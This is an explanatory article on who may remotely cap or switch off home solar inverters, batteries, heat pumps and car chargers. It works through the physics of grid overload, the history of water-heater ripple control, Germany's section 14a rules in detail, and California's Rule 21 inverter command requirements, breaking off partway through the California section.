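# Who can override solar inverters, heat pumps and car chargers on the electricity grid

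## Why grid operators want to command equipment in homes

Electricity companies in many countries can slow down, cap or switch off equipment that people own and use at home, mostly solar inverters, batteries, heat pumps and electric car chargers, by sending commands over a network. A command is an override when it takes precedence over the settings chosen by the owner or the owner's software. Some overrides are authorized by law. German network operators may reduce the power of newer heat pumps and chargers, though not below a guaranteed minimum, and Australian authorities can have rooftop solar shut off in an emergency. Households agree to other overrides by contract in return for a discount. Manufacturers can often remotely access the devices they sold without any grid rule granting them that power.

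A house might have solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and a car charger. The panels and battery feed the house through a smart inverter, which converts their direct current to alternating current and often has its own internet connection. Five parties may be able to change what this equipment does. The owner sets the room temperature and the hour by which the car must be fully charged. The network operator runs the local, low-voltage grid and is concerned about the cable under the street. The system operator keeps supply and demand balanced across a region. An aggregator controls many customers' devices as a group and sells the combined effect. The manufacturer keeps a connection for software updates and the owner's phone app, and can usually change settings through it.

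Aggregators, network operators, system operators and equipment owners can want different things at the same time. On a windy night, when power is cheap, an aggregator may want every car in town to charge, while the network operator wants only some of them to. At noon on a sunny Sunday, an owner would like to sell solar power that the system operator doesn't want.

### Three physical problems

The most local problem is overload. Engineers sized the transformers and cables that serve a street on the assumption that households rarely draw their maximum power at the same time. Kettles and ovens fit this assumption because they run briefly and at different times. A car charger runs for hours, often from the time people get home. *Netzorientierte Steuerung ermöglicht den weiteren Zubau von Wärmepumpen und Ladestationen*, from the German energy agency dena, puts the electrical draw of a heat pump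 in a typical single-family house at roughly 1.7 to 5.3 kilowatts. A common home charger draws 11 kilowatts. Thirty such chargers running together draw 330 kilowatts, most of what a 400-kilovolt-ampere street transformer can carry, before counting any other household use. Heating in a cable grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2025), which the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg wrote for its customers, gives the same two causes of overload, high power per device and a much greater tendency to run simultaneously.

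Thicker cables and bigger transformers would add capacity, but they take years to plan and install, and dena argues that connecting new heat pumps and chargers cannot wait that long. Remote reduction lets the network operator connect them now and limit their power use in the few hours when the local network is at capacity. German operators must still expand their networks.

Voltage is a separate trouble, and it can strike well before any cable overheats. Current flowing through a cable's resistance changes the voltage along the way, by roughly

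ΔV ≈ P × R / V

where P is the power flowing, R the resistance of the cable and V the normal voltage. A house that exports 5 kilowatts of solar power through a cable with 0.4 ohms of resistance raises the voltage at its own end by about 9 volts (5,000 × 0.4 / 230). A house that draws 5 kilowatts lowers it by as much. Neighbours on the same stretch of cable add to the effect. European standards allow 207 to 253 volts, so a street full of solar panels can drift over the upper limit on a bright day and a street full of chargers can sag below the lower one in the evening. Above the limit, inverters cut out by themselves, usually those at the far end of the cable first, and their owners lose the output.

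The remaining problem affects the whole system, because supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Shortages on winter evenings are well known, but the opposite problem, called minimum demand, is less familiar. It occurs when homes supply so much of their own power that demand on the large grid falls to a level at which the grid is hard to run safely.

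AEMO, Australia's system operator, says in a fact sheet that it can manage high levels of rooftop solar most of the time. The difficulty comes on sunny, mild days, typically in spring and autumn, when rooftop solar displaces the large power stations whose spinning turbines also steady the grid. If too few of those stations stay on, a fault that the grid would normally withstand can cause a widespread blackout. Engineers also designed the grid to carry power one way, from power stations to homes. Before anyone restricts rooftop solar, the operator brings transmission lines back from planned maintenance, cuts the output of large generators, asks big customers to use more power and calls on grid-scale batteries.

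The location of a reduction matters a great deal for the first two problems and hardly at all for the third. Cutting demand anywhere in the region helps the balance, but an overloaded transformer needs cuts among the homes it supplies. German law reflects this by allowing only the network operator responsible for the local grid to reduce heat pumps and chargers. VDE, the country's electrical engineering association, points out that this power is a purely local instrument.

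The problems also make each other worse. When the Bundesnetzagentur (2022), Germany's grid regulator, opened the proceedings that led to the present German rules, it expected heat pumps and chargers to run mainly when wind and sun make power cheap. This helps the system as a whole, but it also means that many of them start at once, which can overload a street's network even when every device is running as its owner wants. The regulator wanted network operators to have a tool against these peaks.

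### Kinds of instruction

Curtailment is any ordered reduction in the power a device feeds into the grid or draws from it. It usually takes the form of a cap, an upper limit in kilowatts. Under a 5-kilowatt cap, an 11-kilowatt charger keeps charging at less than half speed, and the owner can still use less or nothing. A disconnection cuts the device's power to zero. The difference between a cap and a disconnection may be trivial for a car leaving in ten hours, but it matters for a heat pump in January.

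A schedule sets in advance the hours when equipment can run. Some New Zealand households, for instance, buy a cheap night tariff under which the network company lets their water heaters run only between 11 pm and 7 am.

A price signal changes the cost of power but does not control the device. E.ON's *Flexibilitäts-Check 2026* (2026), a study by the German energy company and a Munich research institute, describes tariffs that follow the power exchange and tariffs that pay a bonus when software moves consumption into better hours. dena describes a third kind, in which the network operator charges more at busy times and less at quiet ones. None of these is an override, because the owner can ignore the signal and pay the price. In practice, few people watch prices by the hour. They leave that to software, and thousands of copies of the same software reacting to the same price can affect the grid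 as abruptly as a command would.

### How a command reaches the device

In Germany, the official route for a network operator's commands runs through the smart meter. The meter's secure communication unit, called the gateway, passes the operator's limit to a control box. The control box sends it either directly to the device or to an energy management system, a controller in the home that divides one limit among several devices. This route is available only where a smart meter is installed. ntv's *Deutschland hat jetzt mehr als drei Millionen Smart Meter* (2026) reported in September that the country had passed three million smart meters, after a slow start.

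Elsewhere, the inverter or a small box beside it connects to the utility's server over the internet to fetch instructions. Aggregators also send instructions this way, under contracts with their customers.

The manufacturer's cloud is the easiest control route to build, since it comes with the product. In a pilot called Viflex, the heat pump maker Viessmann and two German transmission companies, TenneT Germany and TransnetBW, connected more than 100 household heat pumps to the transmission companies' systems, according to ee-news.ch's *Transnet BW, Tennet und Viessmann* (2026). The aim was to relieve congested long-distance lines. A hundred heat pumps are too few to relieve them noticeably, but the pilot showed that a high-voltage grid operator can control heat pumps in homes through their manufacturer.

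The oldest methods of commanding equipment in homes broadcast a signal to many customers at once. A radio transmitter sends one signal to every receiver in range. In ripple control, the network company instead adds an audio-frequency signal to the power supply, and a relay beside the customer's meter detects it and opens or closes a switch.

Some equipment works without a live command because the installer or factory has set its behaviour beforehand. For example, some inverters cut out at high voltage, and WEL Networks, a New Zealand network company, has configured its relays to switch water heaters off when the grid's frequency drops. Preset equipment responds within seconds, even if the phone network fails. But it can't respond to anything it doesn't measure, and changing its settings may mean visiting every house. Most schemes that use live commands also need a fallback setting, which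 governs what the device does when it loses contact with whoever commands it.

The choice between preset and live control is a current political dispute in Germany. A draft revision of the renewable energy law would permanently limit small solar systems to 50 percent feed-in. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, rejects this. It argues that once a system can receive commands, the network operator should limit it only when needed. That would waste less solar power and also benefit Bitkom's members, who sell the digital equipment. But a fixed limit, though crude, also works on systems that can't receive commands. Even if every smart meter in Germany were in a building with solar panels, well over a million solar systems would still lack one.

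### Ninety years of switching water heaters

Utilities controlled equipment in homes long before the internet. A tank of hot water stays hot for hours, so a utility can cut power to the heater when demand peaks without most people noticing. Goh and Apt, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, trace the American practice to 1934, when Detroit Edison began using timers to interrupt residential water heaters for four hours a day. In 1968 the company replaced the timers with FM radio, which let its operators switch 200,000 heaters in ten blocks whenever they judged it useful, mostly to avoid burning oil or importing power. The tariff still limited interruptions to four hours a day. Customers who joined paid 26 percent less to heat their water, and 95.5 percent of eligible customers joined.

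Other utilities followed. Wisconsin Electric Power started in 1979 with signals sent along the power lines, and by 1985 it controlled 100,000 heaters, which took 2 percent off its peak. Any mass switch-off causes a surge in demand when the equipment comes back on. The company's heaters drew about three times the load it had shed, so it had to restore them in staggered groups. By the mid-2000s Florida Power & Light had 712,000 customers in a similar programme, which it said cut peak demand by a gigawatt.

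Utilities also controlled space heating this way. The Results Center's *United Power Association, Off-Peak Program* describes an American utility that in 1981 set up a system to switch off storage heaters remotely. These heaters store heat at night and release it by day. A master controller triggered transmitters to send an "off" command, and receivers in the homes carried it out. The Results Center also records that the same signals went to water heaters, air conditioners and irrigation pumps. A manual from the US government's Rural Electrification Administration covered radio, ripple, power-line and telephone systems for utilities that wanted to build their own. In Germany, owners of overnight storage heaters paid lower network charges in return for letting their heaters be controlled, long before the rules on heat pumps.

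New Zealand went furthest in using ripple control. Network companies there have relied on it since the 1950s, according to *Ripple Control of Hot Water in New Zealand* (2020), a study for EECA, the government's energy efficiency agency. All 29 companies had it, and it reached about 1.13 million of the country's 2.18 million connections. The controllable load was 987 megawatts, about 15 percent of peak demand. Water heaters usually stayed off for less than three hours, occasionally for five. Ripple control also had the side benefit of keeping voltage steadier.

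The practice is old and, on this record, mostly harmless. But a ripple relay can do only one thing, to one appliance, on a signal from the local network company. A smart inverter can vary its output continuously and push power back into the grid, and it may take commands from a server on another continent. The old programmes could fail to reduce demand, but they had no way to make a million homes export power at once.

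### How many devices there are

Germany had almost 4.8 million solar systems at the end of 2025, from rooftops to solar parks, according to federal statistical office figures reported by Clean Energy Wire (2026). The industry association counts about 5.5 million because it includes small systems, such as balcony panels, that the official figure leaves out. KfW (2026), the state development bank, found that about 18 percent of households have rooftop solar panels. Germany also had 1.9 million heat pumps at the end of 2025, the first year they outsold every other kind of heating, according to Bundesverband Wärmepumpe's *Branchenstudie 2026* (2026). GTAI, the federal agency that works to attract foreign investors, counts 2.3 million battery storage units. The best guide to the number of home chargers is the number of battery-electric cars, which KfW puts at just over 2 million.

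In Australia, more than 4.3 million households, almost a third of all homes, had rooftop solar at the end of 2025 (Clean Energy Council, 2026). Figures from the country's regulator, published in the trade magazine EcoGeneration, show 1.96 million solar water heaters and heat pumps combined. The Clean Energy Regulator (2026) counted over 400,000 batteries by mid-May 2026, including some not yet installed. The *2025 Solar, Battery and EV Round Up* from Energy Matters, a solar retailer, puts the national fleet of electric vehicles at just over 410,000.

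California leads on chargers, with an estimated 800,000 in private homes by July 2026, according to the California Energy Commission (2026). If a tenth of them started in the same minute at 7 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 560 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The cars could in principle matter more as a source of power than as a load. Their batteries represent 18,505 megawatts, more than all the state's stationary batteries, according to RTO Insider's *EV Capacity More Than Battery Storage in California, CEC Finds* (2026). Few home chargers can yet send that power back to the grid.

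### What to ask of any override

With numbers like these, the terms for commanding the equipment matter as much as the technology. The eight terms are who may give the command, what triggers it, how large the reduction may be, how long it may last, how much notice the owner gets, what the owner is paid, whether the owner can refuse, and what record is kept.

Under Detroit Edison's old scheme, the utility's own operator could switch customers' heaters off completely for up to four hours a day to avoid expensive power. Customers got a 26 percent discount and could decline to join. The written limit and actual practice can differ. Wisconsin's tariff permitted eight hours a day, but the company never used more than four.

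Older ripple control systems could not record whether each appliance had responded. Their signals travel one way, so a New Zealand network company could see total demand fall but, as EECA explains, could not tell whether a particular heater had switched off. Two-way connections make such a record possible, but the rules on whether anyone must keep it or show it to the owner differ a good deal between countries.

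## Germany: power may be reduced, but not below a guaranteed minimum

Germany has put nearly all of these terms in writing for car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and home batteries. Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act authorizes the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, to set national rules under which network operators may reduce the power these devices draw, in return for lower network charges. The regulator issued two rulings in November 2023. BK8-22/010-A sets the discounts, and BK6-22-300 governs the commands. The clauses of BK6-22-300 are in an annex, *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023). *Beschluss BK6-22-300* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023) gives the reasons for them, including what network companies, manufacturers and others asked for in two rounds of consultation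 and why they often didn't get it.

A network operator may no longer refuse a new heat pump or charger because the local network lacks capacity. In exchange, the owner has to accept a lower power limit when that network is overloaded.

### Which devices must take part

The duty covers private car chargers, heat pumps (including any backup heating rod), air conditioners, and batteries when they charge from the grid. It applies to devices that can draw more than 4.2 kilowatts, connect to the low-voltage network and went into operation after 31 December 2023. Several small heat pumps in one house count as a single device, as do several small air conditioners, so installing them instead of one large unit does not avoid the duty.

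Owners can't opt out by showing that their street has spare capacity or that they have already promised the device to an aggregator. The rules also cover batteries that charge only from the owner's solar panels, because the Bundesnetzagentur reasoned that an owner could change that setting at any time without anyone noticing. The only exceptions are chargers for the police, fire brigades and similar services, and heat pumps or air conditioners that serve a production process, a cold store or critical infrastructure such as an operating theatre.

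The rules are less strict for older devices. Owners who already had a discount for letting the operator control a device keep their old terms until the end of 2028 at the latest, and then come under the new rules if the device exceeds 4.2 kilowatts. Owners of older devices without such a discount may join but never have to. Night storage heaters stay on their old terms until they wear out. New devices are also exempt if they cannot be made controllable at reasonable expense, but only if they are commissioned by 31 December 2026.

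The statute refers to an "agreement" between the owner and the operator. The regulator accepts that this agreement can be tacit, formed when the owner applies for the discount and receives it. But an owner who wants the device must enter into the agreement, so it is hard to describe as consensual.

### When the operator may act

Under clause 4 of the Bundesnetzagentur rules, an operator may reduce devices' power only when current or voltage endangers its own local network, and the reduction must be suitable and objectively necessary to remove the danger. The regulator treats reduction as a last resort, so if the operator can relieve a cable by switching some homes to a neighbouring circuit, it must do that first.

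As evidence, the operator must also calculate the state of the affected network area from current measurements. This area is the part of the low-voltage network that one or more transformer stations supply. An operator meets the standard if it has minute-by-minute data from 15 percent of the connections in the area, or from 7 percent plus the transformer's outgoing lines. Operators may use another method if they can prove that it works as well. The network company Mainzer Netze wanted to use quarter-hourly readings, but the regulator refused because certified smart meters can already send data every minute.

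This requirement probably protects owners more than any other in the ruling, because an operator that has not measured its network cannot lawfully use the ordinary authority to reduce power.

Once the calculation shows an overload, the operator has five minutes to issue the command. The regulator had proposed three minutes but gave way to the network companies. Enpal, a solar company, had asked for sixty so that electricity suppliers could adjust their purchases, but the regulator thought an hour's delay made no sense for an emergency tool. The command goes to the company that runs the customer's meter, which passes it to the control box. The owner must then ensure that the device obeys without delay, though a heat pump may finish a cycle if stopping early would damage it.

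Grid operators' commands take priority over market signals. If power is cheap and an aggregator tells a battery to charge at 8 kilowatts while the operator's limit is 4.2, the battery charges at 4.2. If the aggregator asks for only 3 kilowatts, which is within the limit, the battery charges at 3. Aggregators that sell reserve power must keep enough other devices available to cover any shortfall these limits cause. Suppliers receive notice of each reduction, but no compensation for power they bought that their customers did not use.

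Operators must spread reductions across all participating devices in an area without discrimination. EWE Vertrieb, an electricity supplier, suggested reducing chargers first, then heat pumps, then batteries. The Bundesnetzagentur objected that nobody can rank these losses objectively, since one household may need its car more than another needs its heating. It also told operators to assume that a kilowatt saved anywhere in the area helps equally. A network company pointed out that this isn't true for voltage problems, because a house at the far end of a cable affects the voltage more than one beside the transformer. The regulator chose the simpler rule anyway, to keep an urgent procedure manageable.

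When the danger eases, the operator has to restore power in steps so that the devices don't overload the network again.

### How much power the owner keeps

Under these rules, an operator must let each directly controlled device draw at least 4.2 kilowatts. The figure is based on car chargers, which can't go below 6 amperes per phase. On three phases at 230 volts, that comes to 3 × 230 × 6 = 4,140 watts. The regulator first proposed 3.7 kilowatts but raised the figure after respondents explained that charging would stop at that level. At 4.2 kilowatts, a car gains 42 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, enough for around 200 kilometres.

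Network companies wanted a minimum of zero for batteries, on the ground that a battery's owner loses only money. The battery maker sonnen wanted the opposite, a minimum that rises with the size of the battery. The regulator rejected both. It argued that a reduction doesn't empty a battery or a car, only fills it more slowly. Buildings are different because they lose heat all the time, and a large heat pump stops altogether if its power falls too far. For directly controlled heat pumps and air conditioners above 11 kilowatts, the guaranteed minimum is therefore a share of the device's rated power P:

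P_min = 0.4 × P

The guaranteed minimum is 5.6 kilowatts for a 14-kilowatt heat pump but only 4.2 kilowatts for a 22-kilowatt car charger. The regulator justified the difference on health grounds, because a large heat pump may heat many flats whose tenants have no other source of warmth, while a driver can go to a public charger.

Owners with several devices can instead have the operator send one limit to an energy management system. The guaranteed minimum for all of them together is then

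P_min = 4.2 kW + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kW

where n is the number of devices and g a factor that falls as n rises, because many devices seldom run at the same moment. Three devices get 4.2 + 2 × 0.75 × 4.2 = 10.5 kilowatts. If the home has heat pumps or air conditioners above 11 kilowatts, 40 percent of their rated power replaces the first 4.2. (Where there are both, the larger of the two results counts.) With a 14-kilowatt heat pump among the three devices, the minimum comes to 5.6 + 6.3 = 11.9 kilowatts.

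| Devices | Factor g | Joint minimum with an energy management system | Sum of the minimums under direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 7.56 kW | 8.4 kW |
| 3 | 0.75 | 10.5 kW | 12.6 kW |
| 4 | 0.70 | 13.02 kW | 16.8 kW |
| 6 | 0.60 | 16.8 kW | 25.2 kW |
| 9 | 0.45 | 19.32 kW | 37.8 kW |

*Guaranteed minimums for homes without a heat pump or air conditioner above 11 kilowatts.*

Direct control allows three devices 12.6 kilowatts in total, but in fixed portions of 4.2 each. An energy management system allows them 10.5 kilowatts and can give all of it to the car, which then charges at nearly full speed while the heat pump and battery are paused. It can also add the home's own electricity. If the solar panels have 4 kilowatts to spare, the three devices can use 14.5 kilowatts while drawing only 10.5 from the grid. Direct control does not take the home's own generation into account,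 as VDE notes. The owner chooses between the two methods. E.ON wanted to make an energy management system compulsory from the fifth device, but did not succeed. Neither method affects lights, ovens or anything else in the house.

The guaranteed minimum doesn't keep every device running. If a device can't run at exactly the level the operator sets, it must drop to the next lower level it can manage. A simple 6-kilowatt heat pump that can only be on or off must therefore switch off when the limit is 4.2 kilowatts. The regulator regards this as the consequence of buying cheaper equipment. An energy management system can help, since two devices then share a minimum of 7.56 kilowatts, which is enough to keep the heat pump on.

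The limit will have little effect on many homes. Many heat pumps in single-family houses fall below the threshold unless a heating rod adds to their load, and one at the top of dena's range, 5.3 kilowatts, could lose only 1.1 kilowatts. Most of the power the operator can cut is used by car chargers.

### One overload, worked through

Take a transformer that can carry 400 kilowatts. The homes it supplies are using 150 kilowatts for ordinary purposes, and 40 cars are charging at 11 kilowatts each. Total demand is

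150 + 40 × 11 = 590 kilowatts

or 190 more than the transformer can carry. The operator can't touch the first 150 kilowatts. That leaves 250 for the cars, or 6.25 kilowatts each, and necessity alone permits a cut to that level and no further. Cutting every charger to 4.2 would bring the total down to 318 kilowatts and leave 82 unused while drivers waited. The Bundesnetzagentur expressly ruled out reducing devices to the minimum as a matter of routine.

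The limit can be somewhat lower than 6.25 kilowatts. Some commands fail to arrive because of poor mobile reception or faulty equipment, and the operator may allow for this with a safety margin. If it expects four of the 40 chargers to miss the command and continue at 11 kilowatts, the other 36 have to share 206 kilowatts, or 5.7 each. The regulator did not specify how large this margin may be. An operator with unreliable connections could justify a limit close to the minimum, and its customers would then get less power because of weaknesses in its network or their own meters.

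With 60 cars instead of 40, cutting the charging power is no longer enough, and only a stronger network helps. Even at 4.2 kilowatts each, the cars draw 252 kilowatts, which brings the total to 402.

### No limit on the hours

The rules don't limit how long power may be reduced to the minimum. A reduction may last as long as the danger to the grid does, and may recur every evening. Someone who plugs in a car at 6 p.m. during an overload that lasts until midnight could get 25 kilowatt-hours by then instead of 66.

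The regulator consulted many groups, including vzbv, the federation of consumer organisations. Some respondents wanted a cap on the length or number of reductions. They asked why ordinary control should have no daily limit when the regulator had capped preventive control, the transitional method for operators that can't yet measure their networks, at two hours a day.

The Bundesnetzagentur replied that preventive and ordinary control rely on different evidence. An operator that controls preventively acts mainly on planning data and may reduce power when no overload exists, so owners need the protection of a time limit. Ordinary control relies on live measurements that prove the need, and an overload is just as dangerous if another ended an hour earlier.

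The lack of a time limit makes engineering sense, because a transformer can still be overloaded after a daily limit on reductions has been reached. But an overload that returns every evening for three winters is also a sign that the operator has not built enough grid capacity, which the owner cannot control. Whether the missing time limit is tolerable depends on how firmly the rules push operators to expand the grid.

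### Preventive control and the duty to expand

An operator may use preventive control only if its planning data indicate an overload and it can't yet meet the conditions for ordinary control. The two-hour daily limit is a total, which the operator may split into shorter periods. It can also stagger the reductions, limiting half the devices from 5 to 7 p.m. and the other half from 7 to 9 p.m., to cover a four-hour evening peak. The guaranteed minimum applies throughout. The operator may use preventive control in each network area for 24 months from its first use there, but not after 31 December 2028.

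Grid operators do not have to reduce power. VDE FNN, the VDE's forum for network technology and operation, advises members to check first whether construction they have already planned, or dividing up their circuits differently, would solve the problem.

The duty to expand the grid is permanent, but it is less strict than the limits on preventive control. If an operator has reduced the power of devices in an area and expects to do so again, it must account for this in its plans and examine remedies without delay. An earlier draft would have required it to carry out remedies without delay, but the regulator weakened the wording after companies warned that a single reduction might oblige them to dig up a street. The regulator also declined to set a deadline for the work, or a number of reductions after which expansion becomes compulsory.

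The regulator did refuse the companies' larger request, to expand the network only where control is no longer enough. That rule would have let operators keep reductions in place permanently, and the regulator held that a network has to fit the way its customers use it. Operators still have a duty, but its content depends heavily on their own judgement, and the main pressure on them is publicity. This protects an owner whose charger slows down every evening less well than a time limit would.

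### What the owner gets and gives

The connection is the most valuable thing the owner gets. Before the ruling, the Bundesnetzagentur observed, some operators had begun to hold back approvals for chargers and heat pumps because they feared future overloads. Now they may not refuse or delay a connection for lack of capacity. However, chargers above 12 kilovolt-amperes still need the operator's consent, and if a large device would overload the cable more than temporarily, the operator may finish strengthening the network before connecting it.

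The owner also pays lower network charges, under one of the options that ruling BK8-22/010-A calls modules. Module 1 is a flat annual reduction, which Pfalzwerke Netz, a regional network operator, describes as the option for homes with a single metering point. When the regulator introduced it, it expected the reduction to be 110 to 190 euros a year, depending on the area. Module 2 requires a separate meter for the device and takes 60 percent off the network charge for each kilowatt-hour, which suits heat pumps that use a lot of power. Module 3, available since April 2025 as an addition to module 1, lowers the charge when demand on the grid is low and raises it when demand is high. In July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Rundschreiben 5 2026* (2026) clarified that customers can order module 3 through their supplier or their network operator.

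A household gets the discount for being controllable, and the amount is the same whether the operator never reduces its power or does so every evening. The household gets the discount even before its control box is installed, as long as it has ordered one.

Owners get little notice of reductions. The operator has to make information about a current reduction available, but owners need something that can display it, such as an app or an energy management system. The regulator rejected individual messages during a reduction because staff should concentrate on the network, and afterwards because it thought the cost would be disproportionate. Owners do get written notice before the first preventive reduction and before the operator moves them from preventive to ordinary control.

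By the 15th of each month, grid operators must post the previous month's data on a shared internet platform. For each postcode, they list the type of control, the number of devices, the average reduction ordered and the total duration. They must also state what they are doing to avoid further reductions and when they will finish. The regulator dropped a planned map because it might have revealed the structure of the network to attackers.

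Operators also keep a more detailed log for at least two years. It records the measurements that led to each reduction, which devices were affected, and how large the reduction was and how long it lasted. The regulator can demand to see the log, but the clause doesn't give the owner the same right. An operator with reasonable doubts can require the owner to prove that the device reduced its power as instructed.

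In return, the owner accepts the reductions and pays for the control equipment. Under clause 9 of the Bundesnetzagentur rules, the owner must also hold the operator harmless for damage that a lawful reduction causes to the owner or anyone else. This protection doesn't cover death, injury or harm to health caused by the operator's negligence, or other damage the operator causes intentionally or through gross negligence. It also doesn't apply if the operator broke the rules, for instance by reducing power unnecessarily.

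The regulator argued that an operator can't see what happens behind the meter and so can't prevent damage there. The German heat pump association had warned that abrupt commands might damage equipment, but the regulator answered that owners were responsible for guarding against this when choosing and installing their devices. Owners asked for a matching waiver in case their devices failed to respond and the network was damaged. The regulator refused because it thought such damage was likely only if many owners ignored a command at once, and it saw no reason to shield people who did.

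### How far the rollout has come, and how often operators use the power

Most of this depends on equipment that many homes don't have. The law required meter operators to equip 20 percent of certain customers with smart meters by the end of 2025. According to MyBusinessFuture's *Bernau Utilities Hit 20% Milestone* (2026), they reached 20.2 percent. But the regulator opened proceedings against 77 companies that had fallen behind, and small network operators averaged 8.2 percent.

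The 20 percent quota covers only customers who use between 6,000 and 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, plus those with devices under section 14a, according to the *Smart Meter Rollout Faktenpapier* from BDEW, the energy industry's association. A typical German household uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours and falls outside the quota. The country has more than 50 million electricity meters, so the three million smart meters that ntv reported in September 2026 make up roughly 6 percent. That is less than the 7 percent of connections that an operator needs for ordinary control, even with measurements at the transformer. The comparison is rough, since one connection can serve a whole block of flats and coverage differs from street to street, but it suggests that many operators still lack the data to use ordinary control, their main power.

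A meter without a control box can report data but can't pass on a limit. Meter operators have four months to fit the control equipment after a customer orders it, and may refuse only if installation is technically impossible. At the end of 2026, the regulator will check for the first time whether 90 percent of newly installed section 14a devices and newly eligible large consumers have the equipment. Households may not welcome the installation. The consumer federation vzbv has complained to parliament that earlier changes in the law worsened their terms for installing smart meters.

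There seems to be no official national total of reductions for 2025 or 2026. According to BDEW, operators have had to publish any reductions they make on a platform called VNBdigital since March 2025, but the ruling does not require anyone to add up the entries. The regulator's annual market report, the Bundesnetzagentur und Bundeskartellamt's *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2026), has a chapter on controllable devices but deals mainly with 2024. Ordinary reductions are probably still rare, because few areas have both the measurements and the control boxes. If so, German households have so far received a discount for allowing reductions that operators could seldom make, and nobody yet knows how they will react to a winter of regular reductions.

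### Solar power follows other rules

Section 14a covers only the power a home draws from the grid. Operators rely on section 9 of the Renewable Energy Sources Act and section 13 of the Energy Industry Act to control what it feeds in. VDE FNN notes that these rules developed separately. They guarantee no minimum, so an operator can order a controllable system to stop feeding in altogether.

A heat pump owner gets a discount whether or not their power is reduced, while the operator of a renewable plant gets compensation for the subsidy lost in each reduction if network congestion caused it. A Bundestag paper puts this compensation at 435 million euros in 2025, out of 3.1 billion for managing congestion overall. The sum covers all renewable plants, including wind farms, so it doesn't show how often grid operators turn down rooftop solar.

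Most small solar systems have long fed whatever they produced into the grid, because nobody could control them. Since 25 February 2025, a law on solar peaks has limited new systems. A new system below 100 kilowatts may feed in no more than 60 percent of its rated power until it has a smart meter and a control box and the network operator has successfully tested the connection. A 10-kilowatt system may then feed in at most 6 kilowatts, but its panels can still produce 9 if the house or its battery takes the other 3. Output exceeds 60 percent only in the brightest hours, so the owner loses far less than 40 percent of the year's energy. Small plug-in balcony systems are exempt.

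The same law stops subsidy payments to new systems while the exchange price of electricity is negative, though for small systems this applies only once they have a smart meter. Payments are extended beyond the usual twenty years to make up for part of the lost time. Owners may still feed power into the grid when the price is negative, so this isn't an override, but it gives them a reason to store the power or use it at home when the grid has too much.

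The 60 percent cap is both a fallback and an incentive to install control equipment, because it no longer applies once a system can receive commands. The permanent 50 percent limit in the draft revision would remove that incentive, since owners who paid for the equipment would still be capped. Bitkom would rather extend the section 14a method to feed-in and set the limit at the house connection. It also wants the government to hold off on requiring owners of small systems to sell their power on the market until the digital processes work and sellers can offer the service at a reasonable price.

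VDE FNN likewise favours a limit at the connection for systems up to 100 kilowatts. Only the power that crosses the connection affects the network, so the operator has no technical need to control the panels themselves. Separate rules are especially awkward for batteries, which come under section 14a when they charge from the grid and under the feed-in rules when they discharge into it. *Den Steuerungsrollout jetzt konsistent regeln* (July 2026), a paper in the parliament's lobby register, argues that such contradictions are slowing the installation of control equipment.

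## California: inverters must be able to take orders

Since June 2020, California has required new solar and battery inverters on the networks of its three big private utilities to be able to receive remote commands. But the state still hasn't settled when a utility may send them in ordinary conditions, or what the owner gets in return. Germany's situation is roughly the reverse, with detailed terms but few homes yet equipped to respond to commands.

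The requirement is part of Rule 21, the tariff for connecting customers' generating equipment to the grid. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (SCE) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) each publish a version, and their regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), approves the text. Rule 21 covers equipment that can feed power into the grid, so it applies to solar panels and batteries but not to heat pumps or ordinary car chargers. Germany's section 14a, by contrast, covers the power that devices draw.

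### What an inverter does without a command

An inverter in California responds to the grid automatically, without waiting for a command. It measures the voltage and frequency at its terminals and follows curves that the manufacturer programmed. It must stay on through brief disturbances, because thousands of inverters dropping out at once could turn a small fault into a large one. It cuts its output when the frequency rises too high. It also absorbs or supplies reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but shifts the local voltage.

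If the voltage still climbs too far, the inverter gives up real output. Between 106 and 110 percent of normal voltage, the most it may produce is

P_max = P_rated × (1.10 − v) / 0.04

where v is the measured voltage divided by the normal voltage. At 108 percent an 8-kilowatt inverter may produce 4 kilowatts, and at 110 percent nothing. American utilities normally have to keep voltage within 5 percent of its nominal value, so this reduction begins only when the service itself has left its proper range. The owner bears the loss anyway, and gets no notice because nobody has issued an order.

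### What it must be able to obey

Besides these automatic reactions, Rule 21 requires an inverter to be able to exchange messages under IEEE 2030.5, a standard that works much like the web. A server posts information, and a device opens an encrypted connection to read it. Both sides present digital certificates, so an impostor can't easily issue commands. A utility and a customer may agree on a different protocol. The requirement, which the CPUC clarified in Resolution E-5000 in 2019, took effect on 22 June 2020 after another postponement.

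The inverter must be able to perform four functions that depend on this link: report data such as its output and the local voltage, disconnect and reconnect on command, limit its output to a percentage of its maximum, and store and follow a schedule. Manufacturers prove in laboratory tests that their products can do this. Once a product has passed, a household can switch on its panels without a working connection to a utility server, and the utility doesn't have to send the inverter anything.

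The utility's server can send commands directly to the inverter, to a controller on the site that manages the panels and battery together, much as an energy management system does in Germany, or to an aggregator's server, which relays them to the devices in whatever format they use. The aggregator route suits manufacturers that already run a cloud service, because they can certify the cloud and leave its link to the inverter unchanged. California's implementation guide for the standard covers the connection from the utility to the aggregator, while the connection from there into the home depends on the company that built it.

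### One "limit output" command, step by step

Suppose a utility is repairing a line one April afternoon, and the remaining cable can't carry all the solar power that the neighbourhood exports. The utility's software selects the inverters that feed that cable and posts a control on its server, limiting their output to 50 percent of maximum for two hours from 1 p.m. An inverter with a direct connection checks the server at regular intervals and finds the control before it begins. An aggregator can receive a notification instead. If the inverter finds no higher-priority control for the same period, it sends an acknowledgement and waits until 1 p.m.

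At 1 p.m., an 8-kilowatt inverter whose panels are producing 6 kilowatts shifts the panels away from their most productive voltage until output falls to 4 kilowatts. It reports that the control has started. A neighbour's 8-kilowatt inverter changes nothing, because its shaded panels are producing only 3 kilowatts. At 3 p.m. the control expires and both inverters return to their default settings. The first household has lost 4 kilowatt-hours of generation.

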